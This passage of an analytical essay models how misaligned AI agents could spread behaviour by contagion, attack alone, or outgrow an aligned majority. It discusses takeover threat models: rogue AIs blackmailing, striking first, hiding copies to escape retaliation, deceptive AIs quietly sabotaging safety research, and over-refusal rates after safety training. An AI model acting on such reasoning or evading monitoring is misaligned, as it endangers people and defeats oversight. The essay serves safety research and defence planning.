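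*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured R directly, for a different attack, in simulated communities of 30 agents that each worked for a different person. Each of the twelve runs, which covered four models, began with three seed agents. The attack reached 60–100% of the agents. Agents affected early on affected an average of 1.3 others with GPT-5.6 Luna and 2.1 with Kimi K2.6, and the other two models fell in between. These early values imply that 24–53% of agents would have had to resist the attack to stop it from spreading. R later fell below 1 as unaffected agents ran out.

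That is far less than the 95–97% in Zhang and colleagues' projection, even though nobody removed affected agents in these runs. The agents met bad material only as often as their users' work required. In a group of 30, a prolific spreader also soon runs out of agents to affect, so R would probably be higher in a larger population. The estimates are rough, since each rests on 19 to 30 early cases.

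The runs support the theory on starting numbers. Four of the 36 seeds never adopted the behaviour, yet every run had an outbreak. In ten of the twelve runs, more than half of all cases traced to a single seed, and the other seeds served "mainly as redundancy".

The most prolific 20% of affected agents caused 69% of the transmissions, and 53% affected no other agent. The largest spreader affected 19 others. Luck explains part of this concentration, because the top 20% still caused 49% of transmissions in the GPT-5.6 Luna runs, where the agents seemed about equally contagious. But each of the three largest spreaders was the agent whose documents the others in its run read most, so being widely read mattered too.

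Such unevenness makes outbreaks less likely to start and easier to stop. At an R0 of 1.5, if transmission were as uneven as in the Kimi K2.6 runs, spread from a single seed would die out about 81% of the time instead of 67%, and spread from ten seeds about 12% of the time instead of 2%. Most seeds would affect nobody, so an outbreak would depend largely on whether one of them was a heavy spreader.

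A defender could also make the heaviest spreaders resistant first. Early R averaged 1.66 across all the runs. Making a random fifth of the agents resistant would lower it to about 1.3, but making the most prolific fifth resistant would lower it to about 0.5. Nobody can know in advance exactly which agents will spread the most, but the most widely read ones are a good place to start. Shutting down an agent after it has begun spreading the behaviour may come too late, because its documents remain. In one run, a single document affected 14 agents directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 cases.

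### When one exposure is not enough

The calculations so far assume simple contagion, in which each contact has the same chance of passing the behaviour on, however many contacts the agent has already had. In complex contagion, an agent is much more likely to adopt a behaviour after meeting several others that have it.

Complex contagion makes the starting share important again. Suppose each agent hears from ten random others and adopts a behaviour only if at least two of them have it. If 1% of a million agents have the behaviour, about 4,200 of the rest will hear from two or more of them, compared with only about 45 if 0.1% have it. Cutting the misaligned share tenfold would therefore reduce new cases almost a hundredfold, and could leave too few misaligned agents for the behaviour to keep spreading.

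Language models show both simple and complex contagion. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated alarm spreading through a crowd during an evacuation, and found that simple contagion fitted the results as well as a model with a threshold. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, factual claims spread by complex contagion, and adoption depended on how well a claim fitted what the agent already believed. Preventing a belief from taking hold in a population was easier than removing it afterwards. Agents may respond to a danger signal from one source but need several sources before they accept a claim they have reason to doubt.

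It is unclear which pattern misaligned behaviour would follow. The agents in Wu and colleagues' scenarios adopted it after a single exposure, which suggests simple contagion, but that exposure was a nearly finished piece of work. An agent whose only reason to abandon a rule is a message from another agent may not do so until it has seen others abandon it.

### Susceptible agents and affected agents

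If simple contagion is the right model, the share of agents that are susceptible matters more than the share that are misaligned at the start. For example, two populations might each have a million agents and an R0 of 2.5 if every agent were susceptible. In the first, 10,000 agents are misaligned at the start but only 20% of the population is susceptible, so R starts at 0.5 and the total grows to only about 20,000. In the second, developers have cut the number of misaligned agents to 100, but 80% of the population is susceptible, so R starts at 2 and the behaviour eventually reaches about 637,000 agents.

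The second population would look a hundred times safer in a survey of misaligned agents. To see the danger, an evaluator would have to expose agents to one another's bad behaviour, as Wu and colleagues did, and count how many copy it and pass it on. The government in the example could then spend its money on making agents less likely to copy bad behaviour, starting with the agents whose work is most widely read by others, even if the 10,000 remained misaligned.

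## The view that one attacker may be enough

An AI that could do irreversible harm alone would not need copies or followers. On the growth, critical-mass and contagion views, by contrast, misaligned AIs become dangerous by becoming numerous. In a population of a million agents, the other 999,999 would protect people from a lone attacker only if they stopped every attack it tried. Safety would then depend on how hard a catastrophic attack is and how many agents are in a position to attempt one.

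### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but we cannot un-invent a technology once we have it.

Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A ban on the research would only have delayed the method's discovery by others, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. One attacker destroying one city would not have devastated civilisation, but among billions of people, hundreds would probably have destroyed a city each. Bostrom considers it luck that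 a bomb actually needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable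 to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 potential attackers among eight billion people. Misaligned AIs could also carry out such attacks, and they would not have to be suicidal, because an AI that could keep its own power supply running might survive an attack that killed most people.

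Cutting the number of attackers reduces the risk less than proportionally. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose the number required is between 1 and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Then 10,000 attackers would certainly be enough, 5,000 would have about a 92% chance of being enough, and 1,000 would have a 75% chance. If all 10,000 misaligned agents in the government's example were willing to attack, cutting their number to 1,000 would leave three quarters of the risk in place.

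The number of potential attackers can matter more while a technology is new. If only specialists in a few laboratories can use it, screening them could remove much of the risk for several years. For AI, the equivalent would be to focus on the few models capable of such an attack before weaker, more widespread models can do the same.

### Many small chances

A different calculation applies if one success is enough but each attempt will probably fail. If n attackers each succeed with probability p in a given year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

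1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here are the results when each attacker has a 0.1% chance per year.

| Attackers | At least one success in a year | At least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A thousand attackers make up 0.1% of a population of a million agents, which was the government's target. In a population of a billion, they make up only one agent in a million, but the yearly risk of at least one successful attack is still 63% unless the additional aligned agents make each attack harder. Stopping growth is not enough either, since a hundred attackers that never multiply have a 63% chance of at least one success within ten years.

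Growth still matters to the extent that it raises the number of attackers. The risk depends almost entirely on n × p, the number of attackers times the chance that each one's attack succeeds, so cutting the number of attackers a hundredfold reduces the risk as much as making each attack a hundred times less likely to succeed. Either change would reduce a yearly risk of 63% to 1%.

These figures are high because they assume that each attacker succeeds or fails independently. Misaligned agents that run on the same model may think of the same plans and fail for the same reasons. If the 1,000 attackers were copies of ten models, and all copies of a model succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten independent attempts and a yearly risk of 1%. Defenders might also learn from each failed attack, although the attackers could too.

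### Attackers with obedient AIs

Aligned AIs can also take part in an attack if they obey someone who wants to carry one out. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, that the fundamental danger is the power such systems confer, whether people or rogue AIs use it. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and easily made technologies that could kill most of humanity. He knows of none, but thinks superintelligent AI might quickly discover what would have taken people centuries.

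Some people would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the end of the world. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed far fewer, partly because its members lacked the necessary skill. Nielsen worries that AI could supply that skill.

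An AI company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen considers this protection unstable because armies, open-source developers and companies in other countries will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. Other people can also remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites a test by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in which a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology. The goal "understand the world as well as possible" is also simpler to train for than a set of limits on which people disagree.

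If Nielsen is right, the government's alignment programme addresses only some of the potential attackers. Suppose the programme has cut the number of misaligned agents to 1,000, and one in a thousand of the 990,000 originally aligned agents works for a person with destructive aims. That makes 1,990 potential attackers. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 86%. Removing every misaligned agent would lower it only to 63%.

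The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that institutions will adapt, as they have to most earlier inventions. Governments can control laboratory equipment, police can investigate suspects, and AI can help both. He expects this to work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up if AI makes dangerous technologies appear much faster. Both this doubt and Barak's hope that aligned AIs will discover each danger first depend on the pace of discovery.

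### From resources to odds of winning

Each attacker's chance of success depends partly on what the defenders can muster. Economists model this with contest functions, which turn two rivals' resources into their odds of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, describes a standard one in which the odds equal the ratio of the resources raised to a power m. With a coefficient E for the attacker's effectiveness, the formula is

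odds that the attacker wins = E × (A/D)^m

where A and D are the resources of attacker and defender. If E and m are both 1, an attacker with 1% of the resources wins 1% of the time, so its chance equals its share, as in Christiano's argument. Other values give very different results.

| Attacker's share of resources | Effectiveness E | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
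| 1% | 100 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 76% | 9% | 0.01% |

The exponent m measures how decisive a lead in resources is. At m = 2, a 99-to-1 lead almost cancels the attacker's hundredfold advantage. At m = 0.5, the attacker wins nine times in ten against the same lead, and would still be more likely than not to win if its share were cut tenfold. The share view is therefore most plausible if m is high and E is low.

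In the table, a "hundredfold advantage" multiplies the odds by 100. It could also mean, as in the offence-defence ratio, that defenders need 100 units of effort to cancel one unit of attack. In that case, the coefficient belongs inside the bracket, next to A, and an attacker with 1% of the resources is evenly matched with the other 99% whatever the value of m.

Even a 1% chance of winning is alarming if the attacker can keep trying. After 69 independent attempts, it is more likely than not to have won at least once. Defenders therefore have to make sure that an attacker that fails cannot try again.

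A high m protects a large majority from a small attacker, but it makes rivalry between near equals less stable. If one of two rivals has 55% of the resources, it wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 73% of the time at m = 5. If the winner takes some of the loser's resources, its lead grows, making the next contest even less equal. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied anarchy, in which rivals can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He concluded that anarchy lasts only if m is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise it gives way to disorder or a hierarchy.

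A low m is a problem for hopes of a safe multipolar world because it helps several powers to coexist but also gives a small attacker its best chance. Papazyan (2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion about coexistence. In a model where winning conflicts depends on accumulated power, large societies with unchecked competition generally end up with power and resources in the hands of a few.

### When both sides invest more

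The offence-defence ratio may also change as AI makes both sides more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growing investment often favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it. If both sides double their spending, the defender may be able to finish the wall, and the invader's larger army then helps it much less.

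Software works similarly in their model. A system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. Attackers and defenders search independently, and defenders repair what they find. An attacker that finds A flaws can therefore use, on average,

A × (N − D)/N

of them, where D is the number the defenders have found. Take a system with 10,000 flaws and defenders who always make 99 times the attacker's effort.

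| Attacker's effort | Defenders' effort | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 |
| 10 | 990 | 9 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 25 |
| 90 | 8,910 | 10 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 |

The ratio of effort is the same in every row, but the attacker's total rises to 25 flaws and then falls back to one. If both sides put in slightly more effort, the defenders would find every flaw. A ratio that is safe at one level of AI capability may therefore be unsafe at the next, and safe again later.

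Garfinkel and Dafoe assume here that programmers add no new flaws during the search for flaws. If AI writes new software faster than defenders can check it, defenders may never reach the favourable end of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which is likely if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools.

The pattern appears whenever defenders can hold any weak point they fully cover, and can cover them all if they invest enough. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors miss and too many would get in one another's way. Suppose each incoming missile faces two interceptors, each with a 90% chance of destroying it, so that on average one missile in a hundred gets through. An attack with ten missiles then has about a 10% chance of at least one hit. An attack with a hundred has about a 63%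 chance, even though the defender has also fired ten times as many interceptors. If a single hit is catastrophic, the same two-to-one lead therefore protects the defender less as both arsenals grow.

### Fifty attackers and five thousand defenders

The discussion of Barak's essay centred on how large the offence-defence ratio could be for biological weapons. Greenblatt suggested that about 50 experts trying to cause maximum damage could in principle build a weapon that would kill most people, if nobody stopped them first. Barak replied that the ratio is not infinite. He thought 5,000 equally able experts trying to foresee and prepare for such attacks would have a good chance of defending against them. He also expected killing 99% of people to be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%.

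Greenblatt agreed that the ratio is finite, but thought that for killing 90% of people it was probably above 10 and plausibly well above 100 during some period of technological development. Even 5,000 defenders might not keep deaths below 30%. He thought killing 99% of people would be closer to twice as hard as killing 90% than to ten times as hard. Another participant thought that the weapon Greenblatt had in mind was too hard to build and that people could eventually counter it.

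The ratio they disagree about greatly affects the outcome. At m = 1, with a hundred defenders for every attacker, the attackers win 9% of the time if the ratio is 10, half the time if it is 100, and 91% of the time if it is 1,000. Neither man had evidence that would settle what the ratio is. Barak said he was no expert in biology and was unsure whether intelligence was the limiting factor for either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models do not settle it either, because the two left attacks with pathogens to future work.

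Defenders may also be unable to achieve a finite ratio. Another participant pointed out that people in 1825 could not have developed a defence against an asteroid in a few years, even though such a defence is possible in principle. Defenders might also face several dangerous technologies in quick succession. If they had a 95% chance of countering each of ten in time, they would have only about a 60% chance of countering them all.

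Greenblatt was less pessimistic about the outcome than about the ratio. He thought people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI, even one much more capable than they are, and guessed that defence would not be at a great disadvantage once technology approached its limits. But protection might require extremely costly measures, such as having everyone live in sealed buildings. He worried more about the period before such protection exists.

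### How a share can jump

Greenblatt also described how an attack could immediately turn a tiny share of resources into a majority. Suppose an AI controls 0.1% of all resources and destroys 99.95% of what everyone else has. The others keep about 0.05% of the original total, so the AI now holds about two thirds of what remains, even though its own resources have not grown. In the share-growth equation, a misaligned group with a growth advantage of 0.1 a month would need more than six years to make the same gain.

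Destroying a fraction f of the others' resources multiplies the ratio of misaligned to aligned resources by 1/(1 − f). The effect is small until f is close to 1. An AI with 1% of resources would rise to about 1.2% by destroying 15% of the others' resources, to 9% by destroying 90%, and to half by destroying 99%. An attack could therefore be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition and still leave the attacker far from power.

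The attacker must also protect its own resources. If Greenblatt's AI lost half of its resources, it would end up with half of all surviving resources instead of two thirds. That could still be enough, because he expects an AI in that position to outgrow the other survivors and probably become able to destroy them. This is one reason he doubts that the last few per cent are especially hard to eliminate.

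Whether others can prevent such a strike depends partly on timing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled a leading AI that wants to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the next AI is behind the leader. Suppose an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence only 30, but the second AI is 40 days behind. The defence is ready on day 70, ten days too late. The speed at which AIs become powerful drops out of the inequality, because it affects both sides equally. A smaller lag helps, and so does anything that lets defenders prepare before a dangerous rival exists.

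### Defenders who obey the law

In their 2025 essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin asked whether aligned AIs could stop an AI capable of taking over. One reason they gave for doubt was that only the defenders would have to obey the law. A rogue AI can steal, bribe and blackmail, but an aligned AI cannot break into every computer that might be running a rogue AI, seize private laboratories or test its defences on unwilling people.

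In the contest formula, such restrictions raise E. If they cut defenders' effectiveness to a tenth, raising E from 10 to 100, an attacker with 1% of resources sees its chance of winning at m = 1 rise from 9% to 50%. The restrictions also undermine the strategy-stealing assumption.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised similar doubts in 2022. He argued that destroying is often easier than protecting, and that well-behaved AIs could do only what their owners allowed. Owners who did not fully trust their AIs would hesitate to give them wide powers. Governments and the public might also reject the drastic measures needed for an adequate defence. On this view, even perfectly aligned defenders could fail because the people they obey would not authorise the defence in time.

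But the law helps defenders too. They can buy hardware openly, share warnings, call the police and ask a power company to disconnect a building, while a rogue AI has to hide or work through people who may report it. Laws can also change in an emergency, as in Barak's example of the COVID-19 pandemic. This helps more against slow attacks than fast ones. One reader of his essay pointed out that responding to COVID-19 cost far more than causing such a pandemic would, and that governments used up political goodwill they might need next time.

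Byrnes's objection is weakest where owners can authorise defences in advance, because people have few reasons to forbid an AI from repairing their own software or monitoring their own network. The objection is strongest where safety requires acting on someone else's property or in a country that refuses to cooperate.

### Making attack unattractive

An AI that could attack may still decide against it. One argument from 2026 holds that a multipolar order can last without a ruler if attacking is against each power's own interest. Suppose an attack brings a gain G if it goes undetected and a loss L if others detect and punish it. With a detection probability q, the attack pays only if

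(1 − q) × G > q × L

A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter an attacker if the punishment is more than nine times the gain. Detection also becomes more likely as more participants join a plan. If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing it, a conspiracy of 100 has a 63% chance of exposure. Small chances add up here in the same way that makes many attackers dangerous. But copies of one AI might be much less likely than people to betray one another.

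Hirshleifer showed that whether peace can hold also depends on how resources determine the odds of winning. If the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources, two rivals will never both disarm, because the smallest force wins everything against an unarmed opponent. If they depend on the difference, a small force brings only a small advantage, and peace is possible when the prize is not too valuable. In his example, the first unit devoted to fighting over a prize worth 100 brings in exactly one unit, so neither side gains by starting. If the prize were worth 400, the first unit would bring in four. He thinks the difference formula suits conflicts where the sides have places to hide and poor information. Both features seem likely in a conflict with rogue AIs, but the prize could be enormous, which would make peace harder to sustain.

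Good defences on one side do not guarantee peace. The Course Correct, a series of essays on technology and catastrophic risk, gives the example of a country that needs three units of resources to attack its neighbour but six to defend itself. Attacking takes fewer resources, even though the neighbour is well defended. The neighbour needs one unit to attack and is also stronger in attack than in defence, so both have reason to strike first. The series also warns that defences against one enemy can help another. For instance, if a country seals its borders against invasion, a third country may be able to release a disease there more safely.

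Partial improvements in defence can make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need expensive arsenals and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and less destructive. That last result is not very reassuring here, because the one-attacker view is concerned with quick attacks that have irreversible effects.

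Deterrence also requires that the attacker has something to lose and that others survive to punish it. An AI that has hidden copies of itself beyond its rivals' reach may not fear retaliation, and the actors Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" would attack even if punishment were certain. He sees no general protection against such attackers except preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attempt. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and software that alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor every agent and the computers it could run on.

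If monitoring stopped 99% of otherwise successful attacks, the yearly risk from 1,000 attackers would fall from 63% to 1%, even though the number of attackers stayed the same. But an authority able to monitor and stop every powerful AI would be close to a singleton, and it could misuse its power. Nielsen would rather build up institutions and defences across society than concentrate more power in AI companies, though he admits he does not see a complete path to success.

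## Can aligned AIs grow as fast as misaligned ones?

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption implies that aligned AIs can grow as fast as misaligned ones, so a 99% majority of aligned AIs would last. But several of the eleven exceptions he lists would let misaligned AIs grow faster.

Some of these exceptions would help misaligned AIs only once, while others would let them keep growing faster than aligned ones. An event that doubles their resources raises their share from 1% to 2%. A growth advantage of 0.1 a month does the same in seven months, and their share then keeps rising.

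### Saving and spending

Suppose misaligned AIs hold 1% of the world's resources and invest all of it, while people hold 99% and invest a tenth of theirs because they also want to live well now. People invest 9.9 units for every unit the misaligned AIs invest, so the misaligned AIs make about 9% of all investment.

Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. He is right if people set aside a tenth of their wealth at the start and leave it to grow, because both sides' investments then earn the same return and the misaligned AIs' share of all investments stays at 9%. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what they might have gained from the universe.

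The advantage lasts if people instead spend nine tenths of their income every year. With a return of 10% a year, misaligned AIs that reinvest everything increase their wealth by 10% a year and people increase theirs by 1%, so the misaligned share of wealth goes from 1% to half in about 54 years. If people reinvested nine tenths, the same rise would take about 500 years. Rapid growth might make saving that much easy, since people who were a hundred times richer could live very well on a tenth of their income.

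### Fragility, threats and risk

People need food, clean air and protection from disease. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, and aligned AIs could not make the same threat in return, because a misaligned AI doesn't have these needs. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they need complex infrastructure. If protecting people costs a fixed amount, a growing economy can pay for it more easily each year. Protection slows growth permanently only if its cost has to rise as fast as the economy grows.

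A minority can also make threats that a majority would not want to copy. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If the other 99% give in, the minority's share rises from 1% to 50% without any growth. This is a one-time gain, though a successful threat may lead to another.

Recklessness can bring a lasting advantage. Suppose a technology lets its users double their resources every year but has a 10% chance each year of destroying the world. Reckless groups, which start with 1% of all resources, use it. Cautious groups refuse, and their resources grow by half each year. The world has only a 35% chance of surviving ten years, but if it does, the reckless groups will hold about 15% of all resources.

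Misaligned AIs that share one simple goal may also coordinate more easily than people who want many different things. Agreeing on a plan sooner would only give them a head start. But if disputes waste a tenth of the aligned side's output every year, the misaligned AIs get a lasting advantage, at least until the aligned side learns to bargain better.

### Can an AI that defers to people keep up?

Dai's main objection is that a misaligned AI can plan for a distant goal with superhuman skill, while an aligned AI may be held back by respecting its user's current wishes, including the wish to stay in control. For example, it may not gather a resource that will matter in twenty years if its user does not realise that the resource will matter. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is getting into better positions and still be unable to respond,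 unless you hand over every move to a program of your own that plays only to win.

Christiano replied that an aligned AI would search for strategies in the same way as a misaligned AI, but look for influence that its user could direct later. It would not have to watch the misaligned AI and imitate its moves. The user's wish would be something more like "make me money, and make sure I remain in control of the company and its profits" than "start a car company". If the user expected other agents' resources to prove more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering those resources too.

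I find this reply convincing about what an aligned AI could do, but less so about how fast it could do it. The AI can keep up only if people let it choose the means, and people who don't fully trust it will want to check its plans. Suppose misaligned AIs double their resources every 30 days, and aligned AIs need 33 days because people take three days to approve each round of expansion. Misaligned AIs that started with 1% of all resources would then hold half in about six years. If people needed to approve only one general plan at the start, the three-day delay would happen only once and would hardly matter.

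Christiano also accepts that the AI must be trying to do what its user wants. He thinks the main way the approach could fail is if the AI isn't.

### What alignment costs

If alignment makes an AI less capable, misaligned AIs have an advantage that nobody can copy safely. Researchers call this loss of capability the alignment tax or safety tax. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that safety will become essential to usefulness as AIs do more work on their own. Customers would then avoid misaligned AIs, so those AIs would grow more slowly. But he does not trust markets to bring this about in time, and gives the example of airlines, which took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold.

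Readers of Barak's essay objected that a deceptive AI could be just as useful as an aligned one until it turned on its users. An AI that wants power may decide that excellent work is the best way to get it, and work hard at everything except safety research and supervising AIs like itself. Customers would have no reason to avoid such an AI. Barak's argument therefore applies to AIs whose misalignment is visible, but hidden misalignment might not slow an AI's growth.

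Greater ability does not automatically make a model aligned either. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* reports 2026 tests in which two Phi-4 models that do well on reasoning problems did significantly worse on safety tasks than a model trained specifically for safety.

Direct measurements suggest that safety training can work without greatly reducing a model's abilities. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models' abilities before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. At each training step, their method calculates one change to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

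| Model size (parameters) | Before safety training | After six other kinds of safety training | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5–46.0 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 60.0–63.9 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 64.4–73.1 | 73.8 |

The differences between the first and last columns are small enough to be due to chance. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by about 0.7 points. The score of a model with 671 billion parameters on a knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

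Test scores in subjects like mathematics don't measure how often an AI refuses legitimate work, and an AI that does so will earn less. After training with SAVeR², the model refused 22% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 5% before. Without the extra training meant to prevent these refusals, it refused 48%.

Other results vary widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger alignment lowered one Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 82% to 66%, while a Llama model lost only two points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which greater safety came with larger losses, and notes that methods for reducing these losses still left a slight one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one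 such method, which freezes during safety training the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text to a model's early training data to improve its alignment had only a marginal effect on general ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

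Even a small loss of performance from alignment could matter if it slowed growth permanently. Suppose AIs grow at a rate of 0.1 a month and that a drop in test scores slows growth by the same percentage, though nobody has shown that it does. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 1% with SAVeR², so misaligned AIs would need almost four centuries to go from a 1% share to half. With the most damaging of the other methods, which lowered the score by 8.5%, they would need 45 years.

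Running aligned AIs safely could take far more computing power than training them. Barak thinks people may have to spend more computing power on monitoring AIs than on the AIs' actual work. If monitoring took half of the aligned AIs' computing power and cut their growth rate from 0.1 to 0.05 a month, a misaligned share of 1% would reach half in under eight years. Most of the measurements above concern refusals or general good behaviour, so they do not show what resources it would take to make sure that a very capable AI has no hidden goals.

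### Does dishonesty pay?

Misaligned AIs could also grow faster by doing things that aligned AIs refuse to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would appeal to simulated audiences. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, the training often made them less truthful.

The strongest case was a Qwen model that wrote social media posts. After training, it won 57.5% of contests against its earlier version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. A Llama model won 52.4% of its contests, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

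In sales, the Llama model won 55.9% of contests after the same kind of training, and real people preferred its pitches about as often. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Even if every misleading pitch had won, those pitches would account for only about 1.3 of the model's 5.9 points above 50%. Most of the gain probably came from better salesmanship, which an honest AI could copy. The experiment shows that competition can make AIs less honest, but it doesn't show that dishonesty makes them win.

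Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates the difficulty of giving an AI good values from the disadvantages of having them. Limits such as a refusal to lie or steal could slow an AI down even if giving it good values took no effort. His extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would not, because it would need the material.

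Many misaligned AIs would face some of the same limits on growth as aligned ones. An AI that wants to make paperclips, for example, must eventually stop expanding and make them. It must also ensure that its successors want paperclips, which is an alignment problem of its own. An AI that does not care what its successors value does not have this problem. AIs that want growth for its own sake therefore have the most durable growth advantage. Carlsmith thinks people may have to prevent such agents from arising or limit their expansion, but he warns that an authority strong enough to do this could bring tyranny or stagnation.

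### When size creates growth

All these calculations assume that a group's growth rate does not depend on its size. With increasing returns, being larger makes a group grow faster, so a high share leads to faster growth.

Tom Davidson explains how AI could have this effect in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AIs and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. Davidson illustrates the resulting acceleration with the formula

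Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two economies with the same k start with outputs of 60 and 40 and neither trade nor share technology. By the time the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached only 60. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller is at 100, and when the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118. The larger economy's share has risen from 60% to 98%. (The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a period before physical limits slow growth.)

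Under these conditions, an aligned side with 99% of output would at first grow 99 times as fast as a misaligned side with 1%. The misaligned side could keep pace only if its k were 99 times as large. Increasing returns would therefore strongly favour an aligned majority, but would also make losing that majority very hard to reverse.

Trade weakens the effect, because economies that trade grow together. Davidson points out that the United States, with a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if other countries traded with one another. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output and would have to limit its trade with them. An aligned majority has more than half, but it can outgrow misaligned AIs only if it stops trading with them, which requires knowing which AIs are misaligned.

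Davidson's most serious objection is that laggards can copy technology that leaders had to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew quickly in the twentieth century. Copying would help a misaligned minority keep up with the majority. It would also help the majority catch up if a misaligned AI made an important discovery first.

A head start could make up for a small share. A reader argues in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it led by years, or perhaps months, in using AI to improve AI, assuming nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Davidson adds that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

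### Chips, power and property

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it acquired physical capital worth $1 trillion, while everyone else had about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year. Davidson considers success plausible but unlikely, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

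A misaligned AI would face the same obstacle, and it would also lack the company's legal right to own chips and buildings. Governments already restrict exports of AI chips, and an aligned majority could similarly refuse to supply chips to AIs it knew were misaligned.

Modest legal pressure could cancel a large growth advantage. In the earlier example, misaligned AIs' resources grew by 10% a year and people's by 1%. If authorities confiscated a little over 8% of the misaligned AIs' resources each year, both would grow at the same rate.

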